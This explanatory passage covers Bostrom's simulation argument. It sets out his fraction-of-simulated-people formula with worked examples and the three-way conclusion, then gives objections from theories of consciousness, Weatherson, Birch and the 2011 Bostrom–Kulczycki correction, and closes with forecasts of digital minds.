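Bostrom's printed range is about ten times lower, but the difference hardly matters. He cited an estimate that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10^42 operations per second, so it could simulate all these lives in at most about 15 millionths of a second. He thought simulating their surroundings would take little extra computing, because the program would have to fill in only the details that people noticed. A desktop running one mind in real time would take 5 trillion years to simulate the same lives one after another, so the argument depends on far larger machines.

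Let f_p be the fraction of civilisations at humanity's level that survive to become this advanced, and N the average number of ancestor simulations that each of those runs. The fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is then

f_sim = f_p × N / (f_p × N + 1)

If one civilisation in a hundred gets that far and runs a million simulations on average, f_p × N is 10,000, and 99.99 per cent of such people are simulated. If the average is ten, f_p × N is 0.1, and 9 per cent are simulated.

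Because N could be so large, Bostrom concluded that at least one of three statements must be true:

1. Almost no civilisations at humanity's level survive to become that advanced.
2. Almost none of those that do are interested in running ancestor simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

He did not claim that the third was true. In the absence of better evidence, he suggested dividing one's belief roughly equally among the three.

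Bostrom's simulation argument assumes that simulated people are conscious. If integrated information theory or biological naturalism is right, a conventional computer could run any number of ancestor simulations without producing any experience. Any conscious person could then be sure of not living in one of them. This adds a fourth possibility to Bostrom's list, and people who doubt functionalism should give it considerable weight.

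Critics have also questioned the step from the fraction of people who are simulated to the probability that any particular person is simulated. Bostrom compared it to reasoning that if 60 per cent of people carry a gene with no noticeable effect, someone who has not been tested should assume a 60 per cent chance of carrying it. The philosopher Brian Weatherson rejected this reasoning for simulations. One reason to reject it is that a person who sees a real tree may have better evidence than a simulated person who only seems to see one, even if the two experiences feel the same.

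Another philosopher, Jonathan Birch, objected that the argument undermines its own evidence. Estimates of what computers can do are based on the physics people observe. If the observed world is a simulation, the computer running it may exist in a universe with different physics, and nobody inside can know how many simulations it could support. A defender can reply that if the observed world is real, its physics allows vast numbers of simulations, which gives its inhabitants a reason to doubt that it is real.

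The formula has a technical flaw, which Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki acknowledged in 2011. It assumes that civilisations which run simulations have had, on average, as many people in their early history as those which don't. Suppose half of all civilisations each run ten simulations of an early history with 100 billion people, while the other half run none but have early histories with 100 trillion people. The formula gives 83 per cent as the share of people who are simulated, but the true figure is about 1 per cent. Bostrom and Kulczycki repaired the argument by adding an assumption that rules out such extreme differences.

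Forecasts of many digital minds support the argument less than they may seem to. Hanson's emulated workers and Shiller's AI friends would know that they were software, so people who believe they live in the early twenty-first century can't be among them. Only Shiller's simulants come close to matching such people, and they would have to live in a convincing copy of the past without being told. Shiller calls simulants highly speculative because they serve no obvious need, but thinks they could be the largest group of digital minds.
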